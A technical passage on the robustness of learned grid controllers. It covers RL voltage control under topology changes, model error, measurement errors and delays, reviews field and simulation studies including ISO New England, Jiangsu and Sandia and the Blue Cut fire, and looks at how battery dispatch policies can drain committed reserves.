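Switching can change x by much more than bad line data does. Suppose a fault disables the stretch of line nearest the substation, and the operator closes a normally open switch to supply the customers from a neighbouring substation. The new path is longer, so x at the inverter rises from 0.2 to 0.3.

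With a gain of 9, gx rises from 1.8 to 2.7, and the multiplier on the voltage error changes from −0.8 to −1.7. A voltage that starts 0.050 pu too high is 0.085 pu too low at the next reading and about 0.145 pu too high at the one after. The swings grow until the inverter reaches its capacity limit. A monotone policy has the same problem, because the upper bound on its slope depends on the feeder.

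A gain of 5 is ideal at x = 0.2, and at x = 0.3 it remains stable and halves the error at each step. A gain of 3.3 would be ideal at x = 0.3 but would leave a third of the error after each step at x = 0.2. Tuning for the weakest likely configuration therefore makes correction somewhat slower but has few other drawbacks. However, a policy trained on only one topology gets no reward for the extra margin.

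Switching also changes which inverters affect which buses. On the feeder with buses A and B, a central policy might use the inverter at A to lower a high voltage at B. If B moves to another feeder and the policy isn't given the new topology, A's inverter may absorb more and more reactive power with no effect on B. Absorbing 0.6 pu would lower A's voltage by 0.024, from 0.970 to 0.946, which is out of range.

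### The ISO New England study

*Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed test of these problems on a utility's own grid model. The team came from New Mexico State University and ISO New England, which operates the transmission grid of six US states. Despite the title, all the tests were simulations.

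The experiments used three grid models: the IEEE 14-bus system, a small standard benchmark; a synthetic 200-bus system for Illinois; and ISO New England's node-breaker model, which represents individual circuit breakers. The ISO New England model has about 21,000 buses and 19,000 breakers. Merging buses joined only by breakers reduced it to about 1,200 buses and 3,400 branches. In each episode, the policy received a grid state and had a limited number of attempts to bring every voltage between 0.95 and 1.05 pu.

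To test model error, the researchers trained policies on versions of the two smaller systems with deliberate errors in line impedance, which combines resistance and reactance, and tested them on the correct versions. One version had an 8% error on a single line, another had a 20% error on a single line, and a third had random errors of up to 20% either way on every line. They trained each policy for 10,000 episodes, tested it for 5,000, and repeated the process with five random seeds.

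Training on a wrong model did little harm. The policies trained with DDPG usually corrected the voltages in one step whichever model they had trained on. The main drawback was that when the reward also included line losses, policies trained on wrong models left those losses somewhat higher. The researchers conclude that the policies are suitable for real grids.

The test doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Random errors on many lines largely cancel. On a path of ten equal lines, independent errors of up to 20% typically change the total by about 4%, whereas x rises by 50% in the switching example. The policies probably also did well because they mostly chose voltage set points for generators. A generator's own regulator then adjusts reactive power until the voltage matches the set point, which corrects for much of the error in the line data. A feeder inverter whose policy sets reactive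 power directly lacks this correction.

The topology tests used a policy trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), an RL algorithm that rewards some randomness in the actions to encourage exploration. On the 200-bus system, the researchers disconnected the ten most heavily loaded lines in random episodes. On the New England model, they tested 20 selected outages of one or two elements. The policy performed well in both, but it had trained on the same outages. In some New England episodes, it also didn't need to act because the outage itself had removed the voltage violation.

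A harder test used ten new outages on the New England model, spread over 5,000 scenarios. The policy fixed the voltages in one step every time. This is good evidence that an RL policy can handle some topologies it hasn't trained on. But a model with 3,400 branches has 3,400 possible single outages and almost 5.8 million pairs, and the researchers chose these ten themselves. They also didn't report how a conventional controller did on the same cases, so it is hard to tell how difficult they were.

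A policy trained with deep Q-learning, which chooses from a fixed set of actions (here 625 combinations of set points), converged more slowly and adapted less well than DDPG, particularly when training included line outages. When the reward didn't favour leaving equipment alone, a policy for the 200-bus system moved all 17 tap changers in 2,605 of 10,000 cases.

The study used steady-state power flow, so it could not reveal instability caused by delays or fast equipment dynamics. Other simulation studies are less favourable to RL. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Electric Transmission Voltage Control* (2020) tested systems of up to 500 buses and concluded that RL needs more research before it can consistently beat conventional methods. *RL2Grid* (2025), a benchmark built with grid operators in France, Britain and Germany, found that existing RL methods struggle with long-term goals, uncertainty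 and hard physical limits, though it covers grid operation broadly, not just voltage control.

### Grid Mind in the Jiangsu control centre

Grid Mind's developers worked at a California research institute, with funding from State Grid, the Chinese state-owned grid company. In November 2019 they installed a prototype of a similar controller in the control centre of State Grid's Jiangsu subsidiary. It covered the high-voltage grid around the city of Zhangjiagang, with 45 substations, about 100 lines and 12 generators in five power plants. Every five minutes, the software read a snapshot from the control centre's energy management system and produced new voltage set points for the plants. The set points were meant to keep voltages between 0.97 and 1.07 pu, avoid overloading lines and reduce transmission losses.

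Diao and colleagues collected 7,249 grid snapshots from 3 December 2019 to 13 January 2020. They report that the software produced valid settings for 99.41% of them and cut losses by an average of 3.6%. It failed on about 43 snapshots, or roughly one a day. Of the 1,019 snapshots with voltage violations, it fully resolved the violations in 1,014 and reduced them in the other five.

These results come from simulation on live data. The software took a real snapshot of the grid and proposed settings, and a power-flow program calculated the outcome. The original Grid Mind design was advisory, with an operator verifying each action before it took effect. A later letter on the system, *Deep-Reinforcement-Learning-Based Autonomous Voltage Control for Power Grid Operations* (2020), describes it as a closed-loop agent. In Jiangsu, however, the only closed-loop use Diao and colleagues mention is a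 pilot then under way, in which RL would switch capacitors and reactors in a small zone. It is unclear from public sources whether anyone completed that pilot or whether the prototype still runs.

The 99.41% figure also comes from an easy test. The team made extra copies of the snapshots, shuffled them, and used 80% for training and 20% for testing. If the split was random across the copies, at least about 80% of the test cases had an exact duplicate in the training set. The snapshots cover only about 60% of the five-minute intervals in those six weeks. Training used only snapshots whose power-flow calculation converged, which may explain some of the missing intervals. Calculations can fail to converge because of bad data or because the grid is under stress.

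A follow-up study suggests that the task didn't need reinforcement learning. In *Rethink AI-based Power Grid Control*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2020) took 10,433 Jiangsu snapshots with voltage or line-flow violations and repeatedly tried random settings on each one in simulation. They kept about 20,000 actions that worked and trained a neural network to reproduce them, a method called imitation learning. The table shows the results on 1,000 test snapshots.

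| Policy | Unsolved cases | Average steps per solved case |
|---|---|---|
| Random, up to 1,000 tries | 13 | 12.0 |
| SAC with random variation in its actions | 16 | 2.9 |
| SAC, always choosing its preferred action | 22 | 1 |
| Imitation learning | 21 | 1 |

Zhou and colleagues say that imitation learning outperformed reinforcement learning, but the difference was one case in 1,000, which could easily be chance. Its real advantage was much faster training. It worked because each snapshot is a separate problem that one good action can solve. Reinforcement learning is more useful when an action has later consequences, as with a battery. Both methods' scores should be compared with that of the random policy, which eventually solved almost 99% of the cases.

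None of this tests the gap between the simulator and the real grid, because the same kind of power-flow program generated the training data and evaluated the results. The test cases were also sampled at random from the same three months as the training data, so many were taken within minutes of a training snapshot. Training on January and February and testing on March would have been more informative.

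### Sandia's tests with real inverters

Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, has gone further by testing a controller on physical equipment. *As data-center demand grows, Sandia advances AI controls to keep voltage steady* describes software that forecasts supply and demand and coordinates inverters, batteries and other devices. After simulations, the team ran a hardware-in-the-loop test, in which real devices, including commercial inverters and battery hardware, exchanged power and signals with a simulated grid running in real time.

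On the hardware, messages arrived late and data links slowed down, problems that simulation had missed. The team could check whether the controller still performed well under these conditions. A typical training simulator delivers measurements and actions perfectly and in order, so a policy can score well there without coping with either problem.

The team then ran the controller in Lubbock, Texas, at a wind-power test facility and at a Texas Tech University microgrid that includes a data centre. At one site, voltage normally ran about 5% high, at the edge of the usual range. The team ran the controller there for one full day and left it off for another, and voltage was closer to its target with it on. This is encouraging because the equipment was real, but the weather and demand may have differed between the two days. Sandia National Laboratories gives no figures for the improvement or for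 how often the controller failed.

It also doesn't specify the AI method. Two of the researchers had earlier presented an RL voltage controller for wind turbines in *Reactive Power Control for Fast-Acting Voltage Regulation of Distributed Wind Turbines* (Jimenez-Aparicio and Darbali-Zamora, 2023), but the Lubbock system may work differently.

### Giving the policy a map of the grid

An ordinary neural network receives measurements as a list that doesn't show which buses are connected, while a graph neural network also receives the grid's topology. Each layer of a graph neural network combines the data at each bus with data from the buses connected to it, so after three layers each bus has information from up to three lines away. When a switch opens, the designer updates the topology without changing the neural network's weights.

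*Topology-aware Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control* (Hossain, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) found that graph neural networks reduced voltage fluctuations and power losses more than ordinary neural networks did on modified IEEE test systems. *Topology-Aware Graph Reinforcement Learning for Energy Storage Systems Optimal Dispatch* (Gao, Orfanoudakis and colleagues, 2026) had more mixed results. It compared an ordinary network with three kinds of graph network, each trained to schedule five batteries on a 34-bus feeder and nine on a 69-bus feeder. The table shows results on the topology used in training, averaged over five random seeds. Savings are given as a share of those achieved by an optimiser with perfect knowledge of future prices and demand.

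| Network | Voltage violations, 34-bus | Voltage violations, 69-bus | Savings, 34-bus | Savings, 69-bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4 | 77 | 76% | 55% |
| Graph, immediate neighbours | 5 | 54 | 70% | 59% |
| Graph, several lines away in one layer | 4 | 33 | 73% | 56% |
| Graph, learned weights for neighbours | 5 | 151 | 75% | 53% |

Only two of the three graph networks had fewer violations than the ordinary network, and only on the larger feeder, although Gao and colleagues describe the reduction as consistent. The third had almost twice as many violations as the ordinary network on that feeder, and its training failed to converge for one of five seeds. After the researchers reconfigured the feeders, the graph networks had no consistent advantage. Moving a policy to a feeder of a different size without retraining made voltage violations worse.

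One likely reason is that the map in this study records only whether two buses are connected, not the impedance of the line between them. Replacing a cable with one that has twice the reactance would raise x but leave the map unchanged. Designers can add line data, but the policy then depends again on the utility's records, including its record of which switches are open.

More elaborate maps of the network have brought small gains so far. *Topology-Aware Reinforcement Learning over Graphs for Resilient Power Distribution Networks* (2026) added a mathematical description of the network's loops and disconnected parts to a graph-based policy that switches lines after outages on a 123-bus network. In the first of three test sets, the average score for voltage violations fell from 0.228 to 0.213, but scores varied by about 0.23 between scenarios. With 100 scenarios, this difference could be due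 to chance, although the other two sets showed similar reductions.

### Drift after deployment

Even an accurate simulator goes out of date as customers buy electric cars and solar panels and utilities replace lines. *Distribution Network Expansion-Friendly Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inverter-Based Volt-Var Control* points out that most RL methods for volt-var control assume a network of fixed size, so they may stop working when new buses and controllable devices are added. A policy with a fixed list of inputs can't accept readings from a new bus unless it is redesigned.

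One response is to retrain the controller regularly. In Jiangsu, Diao and colleagues ran three training processes in parallel, updated them twice a week and used the best model. Retraining keeps the policy current, but each update can change the policy's gain anywhere in the voltage range. The six-week trial could have involved about a dozen different controllers, and a utility would need to screen each one before using it.

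Another response is domain randomisation, which trains the policy on many altered versions of the simulator so that it works reasonably well on all of them. According to *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics*, this has allowed policies to move from simulation to real accelerators with little or no further training. Evidence from traffic signals is less favourable. *Sim2Signal* (Lavoe, Yao and Mohanty, 2026) compared 18 remedies for the gap between simulation and reality across 33 kinds of mismatch. A remedy that helped in one case could fail in another, except where the mismatch was in how actions were carried out. The best methods generally estimated what had changed instead of making the policy insensitive to it.

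In the single-inverter example, estimating x can work better than using a fixed gain, but it can also go wrong. If x may lie anywhere between 0.1 and 0.3, the best fixed gain is 5, which leaves half the error after each step when x is at either extreme. An adaptive controller can estimate x from its last action. If absorbing 0.25 pu of reactive power lowered the voltage by 0.075, x is 0.3, and a gain of 1/0.3 should remove the remaining error in one step.

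Estimating x this way works after a large correction but can fail after a small one. When the voltage is nearly steady, the controller might absorb only 0.01 pu of reactive power, which would lower the voltage by 0.003 pu. If a nearby customer switches something off at the same moment and raises the voltage by 0.002 pu, the measured fall is only 0.001 pu. The controller then estimates x as 0.1 and sets its gain to 10. Since x is really 0.3, gx is now 3, and the next disturbance starts a growing oscillation. To avoid this, the designer can cap the gain and make the controller ignore any step in which reactive power barely changed.

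## When measurements are wrong, late or manipulated

A controller responds to the measured voltage, which can differ from the real one. For example, a single inverter might adjust its reactive power after each reading until the reading is 1.00 pu. If its sensor reads 0.06 pu too high, the inverter keeps absorbing reactive power until the true voltage is 0.94 pu, below the lower limit. The control loop is stable and the recorded voltage is 1.00 pu. A better simulator or more training wouldn't help, because the policy is responding correctly to a wrong reading.

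### From the sensor to the policy

A constant error like this one, called bias, causes a different problem when two inverters share a bus. Suppose one sensor reads 0.01 pu high, the other reads 0.01 pu low, and each inverter has a gain of 2. The true voltage settles at 1.00, but at every step one inverter absorbs another 0.02 pu of reactive power and the other supplies another 0.02. If each has a limit of 0.4 pu, both reach it after 20 steps and carry large currents that cancel out. The policies of Shi and colleagues avoid this because they don't act while the reading is within the permitted range.

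Devices calculate frequency and average voltage from many of a sensor's samples of the voltage wave, and the results can be badly wrong if the wave is distorted.

A central controller receives measurements over a data link. If the link fails, the software may keep using the last value it received. Suppose the voltage reading freezes at 1.02 pu on the line with x = 0.2, and the gain is 5. The inverter absorbs another 0.1 pu of reactive power at each step, which lowers the true voltage by 0.02 pu. After four steps the true voltage is 0.94 pu and still falling. A droop rule would be safer here because its output would stay fixed while the reading was frozen.

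Clock errors matter when a controller combines readings from several places. If a cloud cuts the solar output on a feeder, a central policy might combine one bus's voltage from before the cloud with another's from after it, even though the two voltages never occurred at the same time. Controllers that use phase angles need much more accurate clocks. On a 60 Hz grid, a clock error of one millisecond shifts the measured angle by 21.6 degrees, which could look like a heavily loaded line or islanding.

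Many buses have no meter that reports in real time, so software estimates their voltages from the available readings, a network model and assumptions about typical customers. On the feeder with buses A and B, if the software assumes only half the true solar output at noon, it estimates B's voltage at 1.024 instead of 1.054, so the controller takes no action.

Someone with access to the readings or messages could produce any of these errors deliberately. Random errors are usually unrelated to each other and to the policy's weak points, but an attacker can choose false readings that exploit those weak points. The attacker can also make the readings consistent with one another, so they are harder to detect.

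### How a delay lowers the gain limit

Suppose every reading is accurate but arrives one step late. The inverter then corrects the previous error instead of the present one, and the voltage error follows

e(k+1) = e(k) − gx e(k−1)

We can test stability by assuming that the error is multiplied by a number z at every step, which gives z² − z + gx = 0. When gx is above ¼, the two solutions are complex numbers of size √(gx), so the error oscillates, and the swings shrink only if gx is below 1. When gx is between 0 and ¼, both solutions are between 0 and 1, and the error dies away without oscillating. The loop is therefore stable only for gx between 0 and 1, half the stable range without a delay.

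In the table, the voltage is on target until it suddenly becomes 5% too high.

| gx | Errors without delay (pu) | Errors with a one-step delay (pu) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.050, 0.038, 0.028, 0.021, 0.016, 0.012 | 0.050, 0.050, 0.038, 0.025, 0.016, 0.009 |
| 1.0 | 0.050, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.050, 0.050, 0, −0.050, −0.050, 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.050, −0.025, 0.013, −0.006, 0.003, −0.002 | 0.050, 0.050, −0.025, −0.100, −0.063, 0.088 |

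A controller with gx = 1.5 is stable without the delay, but with the delay its voltage swings grow by about 22% per step. At gx = 1, the stability limit for a one-step delay, the voltage never settles. Without a delay, gx = 1 is ideal, so reinforcement learning pushes gx towards 1 if the simulator delivers readings instantly and the reward favours small errors.

Longer delays lower the limit further. For a delay of d steps, the limit is 2 sin(π/(4d + 2)), or 0.62 for two steps and 0.28 for five.

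Late readings can make the control loop unstable even with the fast sampling that Feng and colleagues relied on, because faster sampling puts more corrections inside the delay. If readings arrive T seconds late, the stability condition approaches sxT < π/2 as the time between updates shrinks, where s is the downward slope of the policy. If sx is 1 per second, any delay longer than about 1.6 seconds makes the loop unstable, however often the inverter updates. An inverter that measures its own voltage has a far shorter delay, so the risk is greater for policies that rely on readings from other buses.

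Fu, Wang and Alyami (2018), in *An LMI Based Stability Margin Analysis for Active PV Power Control*, calculated how much delay the control loop can tolerate when solar inverters regulate voltage by adjusting active power. They assumed constant delays, but delays on a busy network vary.

A late measurement is different from a deliberate lag in the controller's output, which can make the control loop more stable. *Optimal Design of Volt/VAR Control Rules for Inverter-Interfaced Distributed Energy Resources* (2022) describes inverter rules in which the new setting depends on both the present voltage and the previous setting. For example, a droop rule with gx = 3 is unstable if the inverter moves straight to each new setting, because every step multiplies the distance from the resting point by −3. If the inverter moves only a quarter of the way each time, the multiplier becomes 1 − 0.25 × (1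 + 3) = 0, and the voltage settles in one step.

Designers can include realistic delays in the training simulator and add recent actions to the policy's inputs. The policy can then learn to account for corrections whose effects haven't yet appeared in the readings.

### Why small input errors can change a neural policy's output

One reason is the slope of the policy. In the earlier example, the policy with a steep region recovered from a voltage error of 0.045 pu but became unstable beyond 0.048 pu. If its sensor reads just 0.004 pu high, the policy receives 0.049 pu instead of 0.045 pu, and the voltage oscillates more and more widely.

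The number of inputs also affects how much measurement errors can change a policy's output. Suppose a policy takes readings from 100 buses, and an error of 0.01 pu in any one of them changes its output by 0.005. If all 100 readings have independent errors of that size, most of the effects cancel and the output typically changes by about 0.05. If every error pushes the output in the same direction, it changes by 0.5. Random noise almost never does this, so tests with random noise reveal little about the worst case.

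Policies that choose from a list of actions can also change their choice abruptly. The network scores each action, and the policy takes the one with the highest score. When two very different tap positions have nearly equal scores, a tiny change in one reading can switch the choice from one to the other.

The effect of a measurement error is easier to bound when a policy is monotone and uses only its own voltage reading. If the policy's slope never exceeds 4, an error of 0.01 pu can't change its output by more than 0.04.

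### Tests with noise and deliberate disturbances

Random measurement noise did almost no harm in a recent test. In *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Congestion Management in Low-Voltage Grids*, Hoppe, Bouchkati and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to reduce solar output, car charging and heat-pump demand on a model of a real German low-voltage grid. The policy had readings from only 10% of the buses, and a separate classifier decided whether it needed to act. In simulated future conditions, the system reduced the total size of limit violations by 98.9% with exact readings and by 98.8% with noise based on the manufacturer's stated sensor accuracy.

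Performance suffered more when the team trained the system on a grid model with random errors of about 5% in the line data. The reduction fell to 79.6%, and the classifier missed 9.2% of violations, up from 0.3%. Hoppe and colleagues think the policy learned to intervene too little because the altered model had slightly higher minimum voltages than the correct one. The noise in their test averaged zero, so the good result with noise doesn't show how the system would handle biased, late or falsified readings.

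Adversarial training prepares a policy for harder cases by training it on disturbances chosen to lower its score. Chung and Zhang (2026), in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, tested this by falsifying a policy's voltage readings by up to 0.1 pu. The policy controlled inverters, capacitors, voltage regulators and batteries once an hour on a simulated 123-bus feeder with 20 solar systems. Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, used line outages as the disturbances and kept the readings accurate. Their policy, which had won a competition, switched connections and adjusted generators on part of the 118-bus test system.

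The table shows average scores against the strongest disturbance in each study. Higher is better, but the two scales aren't comparable.

| Training and test conditions | Voltage control, false readings | Network switching, line outages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, normal operation | −7.11 | 41.2 |
| Ordinary training, disturbed | −19.96 | −76.5 |
| Adversarial training, disturbed | −8.49 | −39.0 |
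| Adversarial training, normal operation | −6.73 | 56.3 |

In the voltage study, false readings increased the number of voltage violations from 650 to 5,437 over 50 simulated days. Adversarial training eliminated violations under the same disturbance, while a weaker form of it left 257. Adversarial training also helped the switching policy, but targeted outages still caused a blackout after about 28 hours of simulated operation, compared with about 4 hours with ordinary training.

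A simpler kind of false reading gave the ordinary voltage policy a worse score (−23.34) but caused only 3,000 violations. A utility that ranked the two disturbances by score alone would therefore misjudge which one is more dangerous to voltage.

Training for robustness often lowers performance in normal operation, but both policies scored higher there after adversarial training. The improvement in the voltage study may only reflect a weak baseline, which learned slowly and had many violations even with accurate readings. The network switching result is more convincing because longer training doesn't explain it. Pan and colleagues gave another copy of the policy extra training with random outages, and it scored only 42.2 in normal operation, compared with 56.3 after adversarial training. That copy also did no better than the original against targeted outages.

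False readings may still add to equipment wear. Chung and Zhang's most robust policy made between 6.2 and 8.7 switching operations per hour under false readings, depending on the disturbance, but they don't give a figure for normal operation. Their false readings were large, since an error of 0.1 pu is as wide as the whole permitted voltage range. Simple data checks, which the simulation didn't include, might have caught many of them.

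### The Blue Cut fire of August 2016

In 2016, a measurement error caused hundreds of megawatts of solar generation in California to disconnect. The inverters used conventional software, not learned controllers.

On 16 August, the Blue Cut wildfire in the Cajon Pass caused 15 faults on high-voltage lines. Protection cleared all of them normally, but solar plants lost output during four of them. The largest loss was 1,178 MW at 11:45 am, according to NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017). The fault that led to it lasted about 42 milliseconds and hadn't cut off any solar plant from the grid.

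About 700 MW tripped because of a false frequency reading. Each inverter follows the voltage wave with a phase-locked loop, which estimates frequency from how quickly the wave advances. The fault shifted the wave abruptly. If a wave falls 10.8 degrees behind over 10 milliseconds, the estimated frequency drops by 3 Hz (10.8/360 of a cycle divided by 0.01 seconds), even though the generators are still turning at normal speed. The true frequency never fell below 59.867 Hz, but the affected inverters calculated a frequency below 57 Hz and tripped, as their settings required them to do within 10 milliseconds.

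A basic physics check would have ruled out the reading. If a 60 Hz grid with an inertia constant of 4 seconds lost all its generation at once, its frequency would initially fall by 7.5 Hz per second. At that rate it would take 0.4 seconds to reach 57 Hz, but the settings allowed only 0.01 seconds.

The settings came from a misunderstanding of a reliability standard that listed "instantaneous trip" beside 57 Hz. Manufacturers took this as an instruction to trip, but NERC says inverters are allowed, not required, to trip at that level to protect equipment.

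Inverters supplying about another 450 MW stopped producing because the voltage had fallen below 0.9 pu. They stayed connected and returned to full output over about two minutes. Roughly 100 MW more tripped on overcurrent protection on the solar-panel side of the inverters.

The manufacturer and California's grid operator agreed to change three settings:

- Inverters would wait 5 seconds before tripping on low frequency.
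- They would wait 2 seconds before tripping on high frequency.
- After a trip, they would restart after 150 seconds instead of about five minutes.

NERC also recommended that inverters which pause during a voltage dip return to full output within 5 seconds.

The longer delays prevented inverters from tripping on frequency when the Canyon 2 fire caused two faults near Los Angeles in October 2017, but the grid still lost 682 MW and 937 MW of solar output. The *900 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2018), by NERC and the reliability body for western North America, WECC, attributes most of the tripping to voltage spikes lasting less than a quarter of a cycle. The inverters had compared raw samples of the wave with limits meant for filtered values. By then, early studies had linked recovery delays of more than half a second to possible instability over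 a wide area, so the recommended recovery time fell from 5 seconds to 0.5.

Inverter-based plants still drop out during ordinary faults, though not always because of false readings. WECC's *Inverter Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection* lists four such disturbances in 2024, including one that cut solar and wind output by 1,046 MW.

A learned controller using the same frequency estimate would have received the same false value, and ordinary training might not have prepared it for the error. The simulations in NERC's investigation left out the frequency error, partly because the software could not model it. A controller trained on a simulator with that limitation would never encounter the error before deployment.

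### Checking readings before acting on them

Plausibility limits reject values that are physically impossible or change too quickly. A limit on how fast frequency can fall would have caught the false 57 Hz reading at Blue Cut. But the limit has to suit the grid, because frequency on a small island with little inertia really can fall that fast.

Filtering removes brief spikes but adds delay. If an inverter acts on the average of its last three readings, the stability limit on gx falls from 2 to 1.5. The controller with gx = 1.8 in the first table of gains was stable with raw readings but would be unstable with this filter.

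Redundant sensors help with bias. A controller with two sensors can detect a disagreement but can't tell which one is wrong, so a third is needed to let it use the middle value. This works only if the sensors fail independently. The false frequency readings at Blue Cut came from one manufacturer's inverters, so two more devices of the same design would probably have produced the same false readings.

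Bad-data detection compares each reading with the value that a network model predicts from the others. In the example with buses A and B, the software assumed too little solar output at B, which implies a voltage of 1.009 at A, whereas a meter there would read 1.024. The gap of 0.015 shows that there is an error, but it could be in the assumption about B, the meter at A or the network model. More readings make it easier to find the cause. Falsified readings that agree with one another and with the model can still pass the test. A safety filter on the controller's output can't replace these checks, because it would use the same readings to predict which actions are safe.

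When the software rejects a reading, the controller can hold its last safe setting, which prevents the runaway response to a frozen reading. NERC and WECC similarly recommend that if an inverter's phase-locked loop loses track of the grid's voltage wave during a fault, the inverter should keep supplying current based on the last point at which the loop and the wave were synchronised.

Held settings need a time limit. On the two-bus feeder, if a communication failure left the noon setting in place after sunset, B's voltage would fall below its lower limit. After a few minutes without valid data, the inverter could switch to a conventional droop rule that uses its own voltage sensor. If that sensor has failed, setting reactive power to zero would be safer.

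## How battery dispatch can use up reserves or swing the grid

A learned controller that sells a battery's energy too early can't correct the mistake as quickly as an inverter can correct a wrong reactive power setting, which it can do at the next reading. Recharging takes time and draws power from a grid that may already be short. The controller can therefore stay within every limit in its software and still leave the battery almost empty in an emergency. Fleets add another risk, because many batteries may act on the same signal at once.

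### The storage model and the usual reward

Most dispatch studies describe a battery with one equation:

E(t+1) = E(t) + η_c c(t) Δt − d(t) Δt / η_d

E is the stored energy, c the charging power, d the discharging power and Δt the length of a time step. The efficiencies η_c and η_d are the fractions of energy kept when charging and discharging. Stored energy must stay between a minimum and the battery's capacity, and both powers must be between zero and the battery's rating. The battery can't charge and discharge at the same time.

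A 100 MW, 200 MWh battery that is 95% efficient in each direction delivers 25 MWh when it discharges at full power for 15 minutes, but its stored energy falls by 26.3 MWh.

The usual reward for each step is trading revenue minus an allowance for wear:

r(t) = p(t) (d(t) − c(t)) Δt − k (d(t) + c(t)) Δt

Here p is the price and k is the cost of wear per MWh. *Cost-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking and Projection for Battery Energy Storage* (Chen, Kuo and Ou, 2026) sets k at $10 per MWh and adds a clean-energy credit and a penalty for overheating.

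This reward omits any promise the owner has made to keep energy in reserve. It also leaves out the battery's effect on the price and on the rest of the grid.

### A promise of one hour that lasts 12 minutes

Grid operators pay battery owners to keep power on standby for emergencies. Suppose the 100 MW battery is committed to supply 50 MW for an hour. Prices have been high all afternoon, and the policy has sold energy until only 10 MWh is left to deliver. At 6 pm a power station fails and the operator calls on the reserve. The battery responds at once with the full 50 MW but runs out after 10/50 of an hour, or 12 minutes.

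The policy stayed within the storage model's limits, since 10 MWh is above zero and 50 MW is half the battery's rating. It also earned more than a policy that kept the reserve. But the operator loses 50 MW a second time, just when the emergency seemed to be under control.

According to *NPRR Comments and Position Statement* (2023), from the Texas debate over battery rules, a battery with a 50 MW award for one hour may have to supply up to 50 MWh, and a second hour adds another 50 MWh.

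Recharging at the last minute is a poor remedy. Charging from 10 to 50 MWh takes about 25 minutes at full power, so the battery would have to start charging by about 5:35 pm. It would also add 100 MW of demand just before the evening peak.

### Why a policy sells energy that it will need

The length of a training episode can lead a controller to drain the battery. If every episode ends at midnight, energy still in the battery earns nothing. Suppose the price at 11:45 pm is $15 per MWh, wear costs $10 per MWh, and the battery can sell another 25 MWh. Selling raises the reward by $125. If the morning price is $30 per MWh, the owner then pays at least $750 to replace energy that sold for $375, but the reward doesn't include this cost because the episode has ended.

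A low discount factor has a similar effect, as in the earlier example of the battery that never charged for the evening. Designers can lengthen the episode, carry the state of charge over to the next day or assign a value to leftover energy. Vemula and Gajula (2026), in *Adaptive Reliability Reserves for Residential Battery Fleets*, value leftover energy at about $30 per deliverable MWh. That stops a policy from emptying the battery on an ordinary night, but when the price reaches $1,000 per MWh, selling everything still earns more than keeping it.

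Conventional market software has the same weakness. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's grid, dispatches batteries with an optimiser that looks at most two hours ahead in its 15-minute market and 65 minutes ahead in its 5-minute market. If the price jumps to $200 at 4 pm, the optimiser can't account for a price of $400 at 7 pm. According to CAISO's *2024 Special Report on Battery Storage* (2025), high prices early in the day can make the software discharge batteries too soon, leaving them with less energy for the evening peak.

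Tapia and Dvorkin (2026), in *Reachability Guarantees for Energy Arbitrage*, replace the value on leftover energy with a condition on the final state of charge:

P(|E(T) − E*| ≤ δ) ≥ 1 − ε

E* is the target at the end of the period, δ the permitted error and ε the accepted risk of missing the target. With ε = 0.05, the battery has to finish within δ of the target in at least 95% of possible price patterns. The method also calculates when the battery has to stop trading freely to meet this condition. In tests on historical prices, the chance of reaching the target depended heavily on the initial charge and the starting time. The calculation assumes a battery with no losses that always charges or discharges at one fixed power. *Learning Reachability of Energy Storage Arbitrage* (2025) instead adds a bonus to the reward if the battery switches from trading to saving energy early enough.

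A penalty for failing to deliver reserved energy works only if it is large enough to outweigh the profit from selling that energy. Suppose the policy can gain $250 per MWh by selling reserved energy in the evening and replacing it overnight, and the operator calls on the reserve on 2% of evenings. The penalty for each undelivered MWh would have to exceed $250/0.02, or $12,500, to make keeping the reserve more profitable. With a penalty of $5,000, selling incurs an average penalty of only $100 per MWh, so the policy learns to sell the reserve every evening. Charging more than $250 for every MWh below the required level, whether or not an emergency follows, would remove the incentive with a much smaller penalty. It would also give the policy feedback every evening, whereas a week of training data might contain no emergencies.

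### Errors in the state of charge

A battery has no direct gauge of its stored energy, so software estimates it by adding up the current in and out, then corrects the total using cell voltage. The correction works poorly for lithium iron phosphate cells, a common type in grid storage, because their voltage hardly changes over the middle of their charge range.

Suppose the software shows 50 MWh stored in the 200 MWh battery, exactly enough for the promised hour. The table shows the effects of three possible errors.

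| Error | Energy actually available | Time at 50 MW |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 MWh | 60 minutes |
| Capacity has faded to 180 MWh, but the software still assumes 200 | 45 MWh | 54 minutes |
| A meter has been wrong by 0.5 MW for 24 hours | 38 MWh | 46 minutes |
| The weakest cells are at 15% while the average is 25% | 30 MWh | 36 minutes |

Cells in series carry the same current, so the whole string has to stop when the weakest cell is empty. A policy that kept exactly 50 MWh would fall short of the committed reserve in all three cases. A 20 MWh margin would cover any one of these errors but not all of them together.

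Many batteries also have to reduce their power when they are nearly full or empty, which engineers call foldback. If foldback limits the nearly empty battery to 30 MW, it can't supply the promised 50 MW for even one minute. CAISO notes that its market software doesn't model foldback or imbalance between cells. Battery operators report such limits as partial outages, and in 2024 these outages removed an average of about 5% of the fleet's energy range from the real-time market.

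CAISO has proposed excluding the foldback range from dispatch. AES, a power company, opposes this, noting that the charge level at which foldback begins varies with operating conditions and battery chemistry. A learned policy also can't learn where foldback begins from a simulator that uses the same power limit at every charge level.

### Fire and damage to cells

The dispatch policy sets the power of the whole battery. A separate battery management system measures the voltage and temperature of the cells and disconnects them if either measurement leaves its safe range. It has to guard against overcharging, overheating and thermal runaway, in which heat from one failing cell makes neighbouring cells fail and can start a fire.

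As long as the battery management system is independent and works properly, a bad dispatch command should cause lost output or faster wear, not a fire. The system is less independent if a dispatch update can also change its limits. Even when the system is right to disconnect the battery, the grid can instantly lose the battery's whole output.

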